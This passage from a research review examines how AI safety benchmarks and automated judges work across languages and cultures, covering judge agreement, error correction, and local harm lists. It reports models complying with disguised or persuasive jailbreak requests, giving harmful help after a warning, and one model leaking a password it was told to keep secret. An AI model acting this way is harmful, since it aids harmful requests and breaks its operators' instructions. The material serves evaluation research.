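| Safety | 0.42 to 0.61 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Cultural sensitivity | −0.04 to 0.03 | 0.10 to 0.25 |

Agreement (alpha) depended more on the kind of harm than on the language. For the safety of the violence answers, it was 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu. For the safety of advice, it was about zero in every language. (The published figures for advice in French and Farsi are identical, which may be a copying error.) The violence answers were easier to grade because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests or gave standard disclaimers. The judges might agree less about long answers that are only partly harmful.

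Cultural sensitivity had low agreement in both sets. In a sample of one judge's explanations in English and Hindi, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the judge sometimes answered the question as if it were only about whether cultural details were present, and sometimes as if it were about stereotypes or discrimination. A clearer question might therefore raise agreement.

When judging whether advice was safe, pairs of judges still gave the same verdict 74% to 79% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. If the other five judges had called every answer safe and Haiku had called 80% of them unsafe, pairs would have agreed 73% of the time and alpha would have been below zero, much like the published figures. The judges were applying different definitions of "unsafe",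 or what Wallach and colleagues call systematized concepts. A more capable judge wouldn't settle whether tailored financial advice is unsafe, so someone has to decide that and write it into the instructions.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether each judge gave an answer the same verdict in all six languages. When Cohere's Command A judged whether the advice answers were refusals, its verdicts matched across languages 99.89% of the time, but alpha was 0.00. This is the rare-label problem again, and a single odd verdict is enough to cause it. If only one of the 1,800 verdicts (300 answers in six languages) was "refusal", then 5 of the 15 language pairs for that answer disagree. The observed disagreement averaged over all 300 answers is (5/15) / 300, or 0.11%. The disagreement expected by chance is also 0.11% (2/1,800), so alpha is 0.

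Command A was mostly consistent, but there were almost no refusals, so the test couldn't show whether it recognises them in Telugu. On the violence answers, many of which were refusals, its raw agreement was lower, at 95.97%, but its alpha was 0.91.

Some of the inconsistency looks like error. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked them too. In its explanations, the model was generally better at identifying what an answer contained than what it left out. That is a serious weakness for grading advice, where the harm often comes from a missing caution, as when an answer predicts a credit score without mentioning uncertainty.

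Gemini's safety judgments also varied with the style of an answer. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each advice answer in ten ways, for example more formally or with the verdict last, and Gemini's judgments of two versions of the same answer matched 78% of the time. However, some rewrites were more hedged or more enthusiastic than the original, and a hedged recommendation may really be safer.

The study had no human labels, so none of these figures measures accuracy. Six judges can agree and all be wrong, so Haiku may have been the one that was right.

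### Where judges agree with people

Automated judges can do much better in comparisons with human raters. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmful requests rewritten to be persuasive, for instance by citing an authority, and translated into four Indian languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Native speakers scored 100 answers in each language on the same scale.

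| Language | Kappa, five scores | Kappa, safe or unsafe | Unsafe rate, people | Unsafe rate, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.84 | 49% | 54% |
| Bengali | 0.82 | 0.89 | 80% | 88% |
| Marathi | 0.73 | 0.81 | 71% | 78% |
| Punjabi | 0.84 | 1.00 | 68% | 72% |

The study's text gives 0.84 for Bengali instead of 0.89, but both figures are high. The judge had a much easier task than the judges of financial advice. Its instructions included the tested model's usage policy and stated that the request broke it, so the judge only had to decide how far the answer complied with the request. Most of the requests involved recognisable wrongs such as malware or crossing a border illegally. Reducing five scores to two labels also removes every disagreement between a 4 and a 5, which explains why the kappas in the second column are higher.

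In the Punjabi row, kappa is 1.00 but the judge's and people's unsafe rates differ by four percentage points, probably because the two columns use different thresholds. Mondal and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more as unsafe when calculating kappa, but only 4s and 5s when calculating the unsafe rate. The kappas therefore validate a slightly different measure from the one the benchmark reports. On the reported measure, the judge was stricter than people in all four languages, by four to eight points, so its errors could shift a comparison between two of these languages by up to four points.

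Agreement was lower with four labels and less obvious harms. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had 18 bilingual annotators check 3,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts from IndicSafe. The average kappa was 0.64. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" in place of "unsafe", raised it only to 0.67. They take the rise as a sign that many disagreements were borderline cases, but an increase of 0.03 is weak evidence for that.

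### Insults and microaggressions

In *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues measured separately how well models recognise open and subtle harms. They had three professional annotators label about 1,100 toxic prompts and continuations in each of 28 languages, then asked ten language models to apply the same labels. They measured agreement between the models and the annotators with a weighted kappa, which penalises a two-step gap on the scale more than a one-step gap.

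The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well. They did badly on bias, attacks on identity and microaggressions (remarks that demean a group without open hostility, such as "where are you really from?"). People agreed with one another about equally well on all these categories, so the gap isn't simply due to the subtle ones being harder to define. On the three-point scale, the models tended to choose no harm or explicit harm and to skip the middle label for text that is harmful only in context.

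Of the ten models, the safety classifier Llama Guard had the highest raw agreement with people but almost the lowest weighted kappa. De Wynter and colleagues suspect that it often repeated the most common label. GPT-4 Turbo did best, but its average kappa was 0.22 below the 0.62 between people. Agreement was also up to about 10% lower in languages with little online text than in languages with a lot.

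De Wynter and colleagues tested these models in May 2024, so the scores are out of date. The 2026 study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggests that the pattern may have lasted, since its judges also agreed most on explicit signals such as refusals. But it used different questions and no human labels, so it can't show how much better newer judges do on microaggressions.

### The safety institutes' joint test

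Government institutes have compared an automated judge with human annotators on model answers in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, run by AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model out of its rules). A third model judged the answers, and each institute annotated those in its own languages.

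The judge's labels differed from the human labels in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili. This order doesn't follow the amount of digital text in each language, since Japanese has far more text than Kiswahili but a higher rate of disagreement.

These rates aren't fully comparable, because the Cantonese and Farsi tests left out jailbreaking, which caused the most disagreements in every non-English language where the institutes tested it. Most languages also had few annotators and little cross-checking, and the rates aren't corrected for chance agreement. Even so, the errors are large compared with the differences the exercise was meant to measure. By human labels, the share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of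 English. Disagreement on 18.9% of answers could produce or hide a gap of that size, unless errors in the two directions cancelled out.

The judge and human annotators disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal considerations and explained what the test required. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator did not.

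The rule for human annotators was not entirely clear either. One answer explained how to make fake videos of a public figure but included a warning. A Cantonese annotator followed the guidelines and accepted it because of the warning, but questioned whether the guidelines were right. Some apparent judge errors may therefore reflect an unsettled rule about warnings.

Other mistakes were more obvious. In a French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it couldn't reveal the password, but said it wasn't "Delta012", and the judge ruled that the secret was safe. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the answer. Farsi answers often explained first and declined later, or offered a lawful alternative without declining at all, possibly because a blunt refusal sounds rude. A judge that looks for an English style of refusal will undercount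 cautious answers in such languages.

Vij and colleagues conclude that the judge is a useful baseline but needs human oversight. In the next exercise, which tested agents in English and eight other languages, participants used two judges and translated the judges' instructions into each task's language, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

### What grading errors do to an unsafe rate

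Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. Together they determine the unsafe rate it reports:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful in each of two languages. In the first, the judge flags 90% of harmful answers (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of harmless ones (its specificity), so it flags 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8% of all answers. In the second, its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 90%, so it flags 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 15.0%. The model appears almost 40% more harmful in the second language, although the true rate is the same in both. The judge also misses 40% of the harmful answers in the second language, and 60% of the answers it flags there are harmless.

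Judge errors can also make a model look safer in one language than in another. If the judge's sensitivity in the second language were 0.60 and its specificity stayed at 0.98, the measured rate of harmful outputs there would be 7.8%.

Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.088 / 0.88 = 10% for the first language and 0.05 / 0.50 = 10% for the second. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the method to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval.

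The correction needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each language, and estimating them requires people to label a sample of answers in that language. Using the English values for the second language would only change its 15.0% to 14.8%.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is weak, because it then involves dividing by a small number. If specificity in the second language were estimated from 100 harmless answers labelled by people, the standard error would be 0.03, so estimates of 0.87 or 0.93 would be common when the true value is 0.90. An estimate of 0.87 would give a corrected rate of 4.3%, and 0.93 would give 15.1%. An estimate of 0.84 would give −2.3%, which is impossible. In the first language, with the same number of labels, an error of one standard error in either direction would give a corrected rate of about 8.5% or 11.4%.

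| | Stronger judge | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity / specificity | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.60 / 0.90 |
| Observed rate | 10.8% | 15.0% |
| Corrected rate with exact values | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected rate if specificity is off by one standard error | 8.5% to 11.4% | 4.3% to 15.1% |

Judge errors are less of a problem when comparing two models in the same language. With the weaker judge, models with true rates of 10% and 20% would score 15% and 20%. The gap shrinks by half, but the order is right. This assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that anyone who reuses one set of human labels to correct several models' scores makes the same assumption. The institutes' results give a reason to doubt this assumption. If one model tends to put a warning before harmful instructions and another doesn't, the judge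 will probably miss more of the first model's failures.

The same paper also considers an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the human labels. If people find 10% of a labelled sample harmful, and the judge flags 14% of that sample but 15% of all the answers, PPI++ raises the estimate from 10% by some fraction of the one-point difference. It chooses the fraction that makes the estimate as precise as possible, and this fraction is small when the judge's verdicts poorly predict the human ones. A weak judge therefore does little harm to the estimate, but doesn't save much human work either.

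### How researchers validate their judges

Researchers often lack the labels that these corrections require. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched the main archive of language-technology papers and found 33 that used a language model to evaluate outputs in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, two tested only its consistency, and eight did neither. Fifteen used judge models from a single family.

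The figure of 23 is less reassuring than it sounds, because a paper counts even if it checked its judge in only one language. One study built a judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where doubts about judges are smallest. Only four of the 33 papers graded safety or toxicity, and the survey classified three of those four as making no direct check of the judge. The survey searched one archive by keyword for papers up to November 2025, so it may have missed others.

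A human check of an automated judge can also fall short when it covers every language. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to grade answers in ten languages and compared its grades with people's on 300 of them. GPT-4o and the people disagreed on 4.6%. The sample had only 30 answers per language, which at the study's unsafe rates (5% to 22%) would typically include between one and seven harmful ones, too few to estimate sensitivity. For low-resource languages, people labelled Google's English translations, so their labels can't reveal errors from misreading the original Swahili or Javanese.

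### Do several judges do better than one?

Taking a majority vote among several automated judges may not replace human labels, because models learn from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes. If five judges were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time, but shared mistakes reduce that gain.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on a classification task with labels such as "contradiction". The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this to a number of independent votes:

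effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges correlated at r = 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one item in the whole set. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median score of several judges on seven sets of graded items and found no set on which the median was reliably better than the best single judge. That is a demanding comparison, because the best judge can't be identified without human labels.

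Neither study graded harm, so the exact numbers may not apply to safety benchmarks. A jury would also fail on overt harms if its judges were all misled by warnings at the start of a response. Financial advice poses a different problem, because the majority would outvote Haiku and the choice of judges would then decide a question of policy. Changing the jury's members could change the unsafe rate, as swapping scorers can in English.

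Juries can still help people decide which outputs to review. Split verdicts are good candidates, and reviewers can add a random sample of unanimous ones to catch errors that all the judges share.

### Judging without any labels

Some organisations have to choose a model before anyone has labelled answers in their language. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) consider a Norwegian public agency in this position. In their tool, SimpleAudit, one model writes a user's messages, the model under test replies, and a judge rates the conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The tool averages the ratings over a fixed set of scenarios and rescales the result to 0–100.

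Gautam and colleagues propose three checks to use instead of agreement with human labels, and they ran them on eight Norwegian scenarios. First, the scores should separate ordinary models from copies altered to stop refusing. With the more reliable judges, a randomly chosen run of an ordinary model scored higher than a run of its altered copy at least 89% of the time. Second, the model under test should affect the scores more than the judge or the model that plays the user does. Its effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.52, compared with 0.25 for the judge and 0.28 for the model that plays the user. Third, repeated runs should give similar scores, and averages over ten runs were stable to within about one point.

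Telling a model apart from a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests is an easy test, as the comparison of English benchmarks showed. A judge could pass it and still rank two ordinary models in the wrong order. Gautam and colleagues say the checks don't establish that a score reflects safety in real use, and that scores are comparable only if the judge and the rest of the set-up stay the same.

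Gautam and colleagues also compared judges of different sizes with GPT-5. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the failures that GPT-5 rated as severe. Two larger judges that can still run on an organisation's own computers did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 differed from its own earlier verdicts on about 4%. A judge can make such errors and still rank the models correctly, so the researchers recommend reporting the rate of the most severe failures separately from the average. But GPT-5 is also an automated judge, so this comparison won't reveal any errors it shares with the smaller judges in Norwegian.

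## Does a list of harms written in one culture fit another?

Even with perfect translations and a perfect judge, a benchmark can only test for the harms on its list. HarmBench's list came from the policies of four American companies, and such a list works better abroad for some harms than for others.

People almost everywhere object to some harms, such as a chatbot explaining suicide methods or helping someone sell drugs online. Fraud is also wrong everywhere, but its methods can be local. In South Korea, many tenants give the landlord a large lump-sum deposit, called *jeonse*, instead of paying monthly rent. Even a well-translated list of English fraud requests would not include a request to forge the property register to hide a mortgage from such a tenant. Other acts are offensive or illegal only in some places. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States, and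 many people in Türkiye find it disrespectful to throw away bread.

A model should refuse to help with the *jeonse* fraud, but it only needs to explain the custom to a user who plans to throw away bread at a Turkish dinner.

### Ten countries, two tests

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested both responses in ten countries, including France, Germany, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates. Its harmful requests cover 25 kinds of harm that are the same in every country and 25 specific to each one. A language model with web search proposed the local harms, a second model filtered them, and two native speakers per country ranked those that remained. Language models then wrote 450 requests per country in the local language and disguised them, for example as a professor's appeal for research data.

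The cultural test has 100 scenarios per country. In each one, the user is about to unknowingly break a local taboo or law, and the relevant detail is buried in a longer request, such as help with a budget. The model succeeds if it points out the problem. Native speakers also chose the final scenarios. They nearly always agreed on whether a scenario was valid, but only moderately on how sensitive or country-specific it was (weighted kappas of about 0.5). GPT-5.2, which judged the answers, matched human labels on 83% of the answers to harmful requests and 88% of the cultural answers in a sample from seven countries.

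| Model | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Noticed the taboo in a longer request | Noticed the taboo in a short question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 68.2% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 72.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.1% | 60.4% | 87.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 63.6% | 93.0% |
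| GPT-5 mini | 59.2% | 42.8% | 82.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 11.5% | 58.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% | 69.8% |

The first column is a poor basis for comparing companies. Choi and colleagues kept only disguises that had already worked on one of three older or smaller models, two from OpenAI and one from Google, so the requests may be especially suited to exploiting weaknesses in those companies' models.

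Across all ten models, those that gave fewer harmful answers tended to notice more taboos (r = −0.74). Much of this correlation comes from the three models that anyone can download, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Among the other seven, the correlation was −0.27 and not statistically significant. Choi and colleagues rightly conclude that developers should report the two results separately, but seven models are too few to show that the two abilities are unrelated. The 95% interval runs from about −0.85 to 0.61, and leaving out Grok would change the correlation to −0.57. The results for individual models are better evidence for separate reporting. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the most taboos but gave harmful answers to 43% of the disguised requests. Grok gave fewer harmful answers than Gemini but noticed only a quarter of the taboos.

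The last two columns suggest that models can often identify a taboo but don't mention it during another task. On average, they identified 83% of the taboos in short questions and 50% in longer requests. Language difficulties don't seem to be the main reason. When Choi and colleagues also gave models the scenarios for seven countries in English, the average was 47.5% in either language. However, all the scenarios contain a violation, so the test doesn't penalise needless warnings.

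Models built for a particular country did worse. The best of 27 such models detected 30% of the taboos, and most detected fewer than 15%. South Korea's A.X-K1 scored 82.4% on a test of general knowledge in Korean, close to GPT-5.4's 84.6%, but detected 7% of the Korean taboos, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4. Some of these models also gave few harmful answers only because they deflected. France's CroissantLLM had an unsafe rate of 8%, but 63% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent.

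Models gave harmful answers to 45.3% of requests about country-specific harms and 44.2% of requests about shared ones. This gap is smaller than one might expect if safeguards were tuned to an American list. Choi and colleagues point out that the shared requests also mentioned local banks and apps, which would narrow the gap. The gap may also be small because a language model found the local harms, so other models may know about them too.

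### Local norms in Southeast Asia and Africa

A scoring classifier trained on one culture's list of harms may also misjudge text from another culture. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SEA-SafeguardBench* with 13,830 prompts and 7,810 answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They hired 50 students from the region, who proposed 1,338 cultural topics and wrote a safe and a harmful prompt about each. Most classifiers handled these prompts well, so unfamiliar festivals and place names were not a serious obstacle.

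A harder set concerned things that people should not do in each country. The researchers used templates to turn these into requests, such as one for an article encouraging the behaviour. Four annotators then labelled each request and answer safe, sensitive or harmful, and they labelled about half of the requests sensitive. They disagreed, for example, about whether it was safe to criticise Thailand's royal family, which is legal there, although insulting the family is not.

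Tasawong and colleagues scored classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect classifier scores 100, and one that guesses scores roughly the percentage of texts that are harmful. The average score for prompts was about 36 points lower on this set than on general English-language harms. But harmful prompts made up 58% of the general set and 22% of this one, so a guessing classifier would also have scored 36 points lower. The results for answers are better evidence, because the share that counted as harmful was similar in the two sets (42% and about 39%) and scores still fell by 21 points. Translating the texts from English into the local languages lowered scores by only about six points, so local norms seem to have affected scores more than language did. But annotators had labelled about 85% of the "harmful" answers in this set "sensitive", so the classifiers may have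 been wrong mainly where local people were also unsure.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions from 155 African experts, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders from six countries. One question concerned a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Two other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate put everything into African languages. Four native speakers each read 20 translated examples, in four of the final ten languages, to help set the cut-off for an automatic quality check.

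The task was to decide whether a conversation broke the rules. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and rules translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The cultural content is the same in all three columns, so the falling scores measure the effect of language and translation, although Abdullahi and colleagues read them as a failure to transfer across both languages and cultures. The first column is better evidence about culture. DeepSeek and gpt-oss-safeguard did very well on African subject matter when the rules were in English, while Llama Guard, which relies on its own fixed list of harms, did badly. CultureGuard also uses a fixed list but scored 87, so a fixed list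 is not always such a handicap. The experts had a smaller part than the figure of 155 suggests, because they supplied the questions but GPT-5 decided what counted as an acceptable answer.

### Stereotypes that change with the language

Researchers can also look for harms without listing them first. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and left the rest to the model. Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes. The researchers looked for pairs of attributes that occurred together more often than chance would explain and had a lift of at least 2, where

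lift = share of characters with attribute B among those given attribute A / share with B among all characters

If 5% of all characters are Jewish but 15% of high-income characters are, the association between being Jewish and having a high income has a lift of 3. Le Jeune and colleagues found 1,580 such associations. They then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations.

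About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten prompt languages. English stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages tied to developing countries. An association between women and administrative jobs appeared in all ten. These counts probably overstate the differences between languages, because an association that narrowly misses the threshold in a language counts as absent from it. But harmless associations faced the same threshold and were less confined to particular languages.

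The 23 models also rated the associations, and their average ratings correlated with people's at 0.62. The models rated stereotypes about income, education, age, religion and immigration status as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful, but the gaps were at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Le Jeune and colleagues call these gaps blind spots and note that gender has long been a focus of fairness research. Education and income featured in many of the harmful associations that the models wrote, so a model asked to check its own stories may underrate the harm of the stereotypes it produces most.

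All the raters lived in the UK and 90% were White, so a "blind spot" here means a difference from British opinion. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a uniform panel because raters from many cultures would disagree more. They treat their counts as lower bounds because British raters may miss insults that are obvious in India. But British raters may also object to associations that people elsewhere consider harmless, so the true counts could be lower in some languages. Even this open-ended method depends on a list of 19 attributes, which does not include caste, so the Hindi stories could not reveal a stereotype about caste.

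### Why searching a list harder doesn't extend it

Gaikwad meant the six-language laptop test to help show that human testers are still needed, which some people doubt because automated attackers now find more failures on standard benchmarks at lower cost. Gaikwad argues that these comparisons cover only a fixed list of harms, which reflects the languages, laws and institutions known to the people who wrote it. A test built from the list will rarely turn up a harm they left out, and searching the list more thoroughly won't reveal the omission. Finding a missing kind of harm usually takes someone who knows the place where it happens.

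He draws parallels with cryptography and medicine. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged security systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and found that almost all of it came from mistakes such as faulty installation and careless procedures, rather than from breaking the codes. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials. The trials could be sound for the men who took part and still miss a drug's effects on women. In both fields, running more of the same tests would not have exposed the problem.

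Once a model is in use, people report what goes wrong, and developers add the new harms to their lists. Gaikwad accepts that these reports help fill gaps in the lists but argues that how much they help depends on who can report an incident and in what language. Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so a harm to Yoruba speakers may never reach them. Updating the list faster then adds more of the kinds of harm that were already being reported.

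This answer shows that incident reporting is skewed, but the skew can be reduced. Anderson's survey was a study of real incidents, so the cash-machine example partly supports the reply. Companies also have user logs in every language their customers write in, but someone with local knowledge still has to recognise the harm in a Yoruba conversation.

Gaikwad names three results that would count against him:

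- an automated attacker limited to an English-centred list finds local harms elsewhere as often as local testers do;
- the harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and countries;
- incident reporting shows no bias by language or access, and developers act on reports in other languages as quickly as on English ones.

He presents his own experiment as a first test of the second prediction. But the experiment used translated HarmBench requests, so every harm in it was already on the list, and it can't test coverage. He also cites UbuntuGuard, which mainly shows a loss of accuracy in translation.

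In XL-SafetyBench, a language model proposed *jeonse* fraud and hundreds of other local harms, so automation can extend a list of harms when researchers let it search beyond what is already there. But the native speakers only chose among the model's proposals, and nobody measured what the model had missed.

A second, independent list would help estimate how many harms are missing. Suppose a model and a group of Koreans each name 20 local harms, and 10 appear on both lists. The model found half of the harms the Koreans named, so it probably found about half of all local harms, which suggests a total of 40. The two lists together contain 30, so about 10 are on neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate shows that the combined list is incomplete, but it doesn't identify the missing harms, and it will be too low if everyone thinks of the same prominent ones.

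### Countries are not cultures

Benchmarks written for particular countries also have problems. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 cultural benchmarks and found that six treat countries as cultures. One puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Many others use a few annotators to represent a whole group, or treat the majority's answer as representative of the culture. Anthropologists see culture as something that people practise and argue about, and that differs by class, generation and religion within one country. They have long rejected the idea that a culture is a fixed list of traits.

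Survey answers are another weak substitute for observing what people do. A person may tell a researcher that a behaviour is unacceptable and still tolerate it from a cousin at a wedding. A rating from 1 to 5 leaves out who was involved and what was at stake. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose their 20 benchmarks by hand, so their review can't show how common these faults are across benchmarks in general.

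Similar objections apply to the newer safety benchmarks. XL-SafetyBench uses Hindi to represent India, and SEA-SafeguardBench uses Tamil to represent Singapore, although most Singaporeans speak other languages at home. All 50 of SEA-SafeguardBench's annotators were students at a top university. Choi and colleagues used a model to search for taboos, and told it to leave out any that three or more other countries share and to prefer those that only locals know. Those instructions build the idea of one culture per country into the test. They also favour obscure customs over common ones, so the average of 50% doesn't measure how often models miss the taboos that travellers are most likely to break.

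AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that anthropologists and community members help design benchmarks from the start, and that researchers record disagreement instead of removing it. They would keep country as one category among several. Country is often the right category for laws, because rules on matters such as insulting a king differ between countries.

### When local standards conflict with a minority's rights

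The hardest cases arise when a law or a majority treats a minority's ordinary life as harmful. Tasawong and colleagues told the people writing prompts to count a prompt as harmful if it encourages something taboo in their country "by law or culture". Sex between men is a crime in Malaysia, one of the countries they covered, so a gay Malaysian's request for dating advice could count as harmful under their rule. A benchmark built on such labels would score a refusal as safe and a helpful answer as unsafe.

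A universalist would say that rights exist to protect people from governments and majorities, so a safety standard that follows local opinion fails where people need protection. Universalists can also deny that human rights are a Western export, since drafters from China and Lebanon helped write the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and no country voted against it in 1948. The anthropologists' criticism also supports their case. Gay Malaysians are part of Malaysian culture, and the law in question goes back to British colonial rule, so treating the law as the authentic local view ignores its history and the people it affects.

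The strongest localist argument is about who decides, and it doesn't require defending that law. In practice, a few companies and universities, mostly in rich Western countries, wrote the "universal" lists of harms. Branford and Kraft count cultural imperialism among the injustices of benchmarking, and Abdullahi and colleagues want regions to have "a measure of sovereignty" over what counts as acceptable. Agreement on rights doesn't produce a single list either. Germany and the United States both protect free speech, but they disagree about Holocaust denial. Local people also understand the risks better, and they are the ones who face them. A user in Thailand who speaks openly about the king because an outsider encouraged it could go to prison.

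A benchmark can resolve part of the conflict by treating a warning differently from a refusal. A model can warn the Malaysian user about the legal danger and still answer his question, which respects both his rights and the localist's point about risk. On matters of etiquette, such as the Turkish custom about bread, the benchmark can follow local opinion because nobody's rights are at stake. Where countries that protect rights set different limits, as with Holocaust denial, local law is a reasonable default.

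The universalist argument is stronger when a local standard would deny a minority help that everyone else receives. Someone still has to decide which laws do that, and at present companies make most of those decisions. Benchmark makers can at least state which standard each label follows and report separate scores for local law, local custom and human rights. Answering a gay user's question in Malaysia would then not lower a model's human-rights score.

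## How much does the social setting change what counts as harmful?

"Go back where you came from" is an insult when a man shouts it at a stranger on a bus. A historian who quotes it in a book about immigration is documenting the insult. Two sisters from an immigrant family may say it as a joke when one complains about the weather. A scorer that receives only the sentence has to give all three uses the same verdict, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the three uses apart.

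Some harms depend much less on the social setting than others. Working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous almost regardless of who asks for them. The setting matters more for insults, remarks about identity and personal advice.

### Six characteristics of harmful text

Rauh, Mellor and colleagues tested Gopher, an early DeepMind language model, and then proposed six characteristics that designers of harm benchmarks should consider (*Characteristics of Harmful Text*, 2022).

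| Characteristic | What it covers | What it demands of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Harm definition | The real effect on people that the score stands for | State what the harm includes and excludes, and check that the metric still matches |
| Representation, allocation and capability | Demeaning a group, denying it resources such as loans, or serving it less well | Say which of these the score measures, and compare groups |
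| Instance or distribution | One harmful answer, or a harmful pattern across many | Count bad answers for the first, and compare totals for the second |
| Context | The surrounding text, the application and the society | Say which settings the score applies to |
| Recipient | The subject of the text, its reader, its apparent author, or society at large | Say who suffers the harm |
| Demographic groups | The groups that the harm affects | Choose comparisons that reflect real differences in power, and check that the text identifies the groups |

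Some harms appear only across many outputs. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless on its own, but a model that nearly always makes doctors male has a harmful pattern that no grader could find by reading one answer. The surrounding text can also change whether a sentence is harmful. "They should all be killed" sounds like a threat, but it is harmless if the previous sentence is about faulty computer experiments.

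Rauh and colleagues compared 17 benchmarks and found that only four tested for single harmful answers. Most used short texts, all were in English, and none directly measured the denial of resources. They also found that Perspective defines toxicity by whether a text might make readers leave a discussion, but many benchmarks that used it were about harm to the people the text describes.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

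A scorer without context has to rely on vocabulary and style, so its mistakes tend to affect some groups more than others. The best-known evidence is several years old. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study in which models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them. In 2021, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes scored tweets by prominent American drag queens, and many of their accounts scored as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts.

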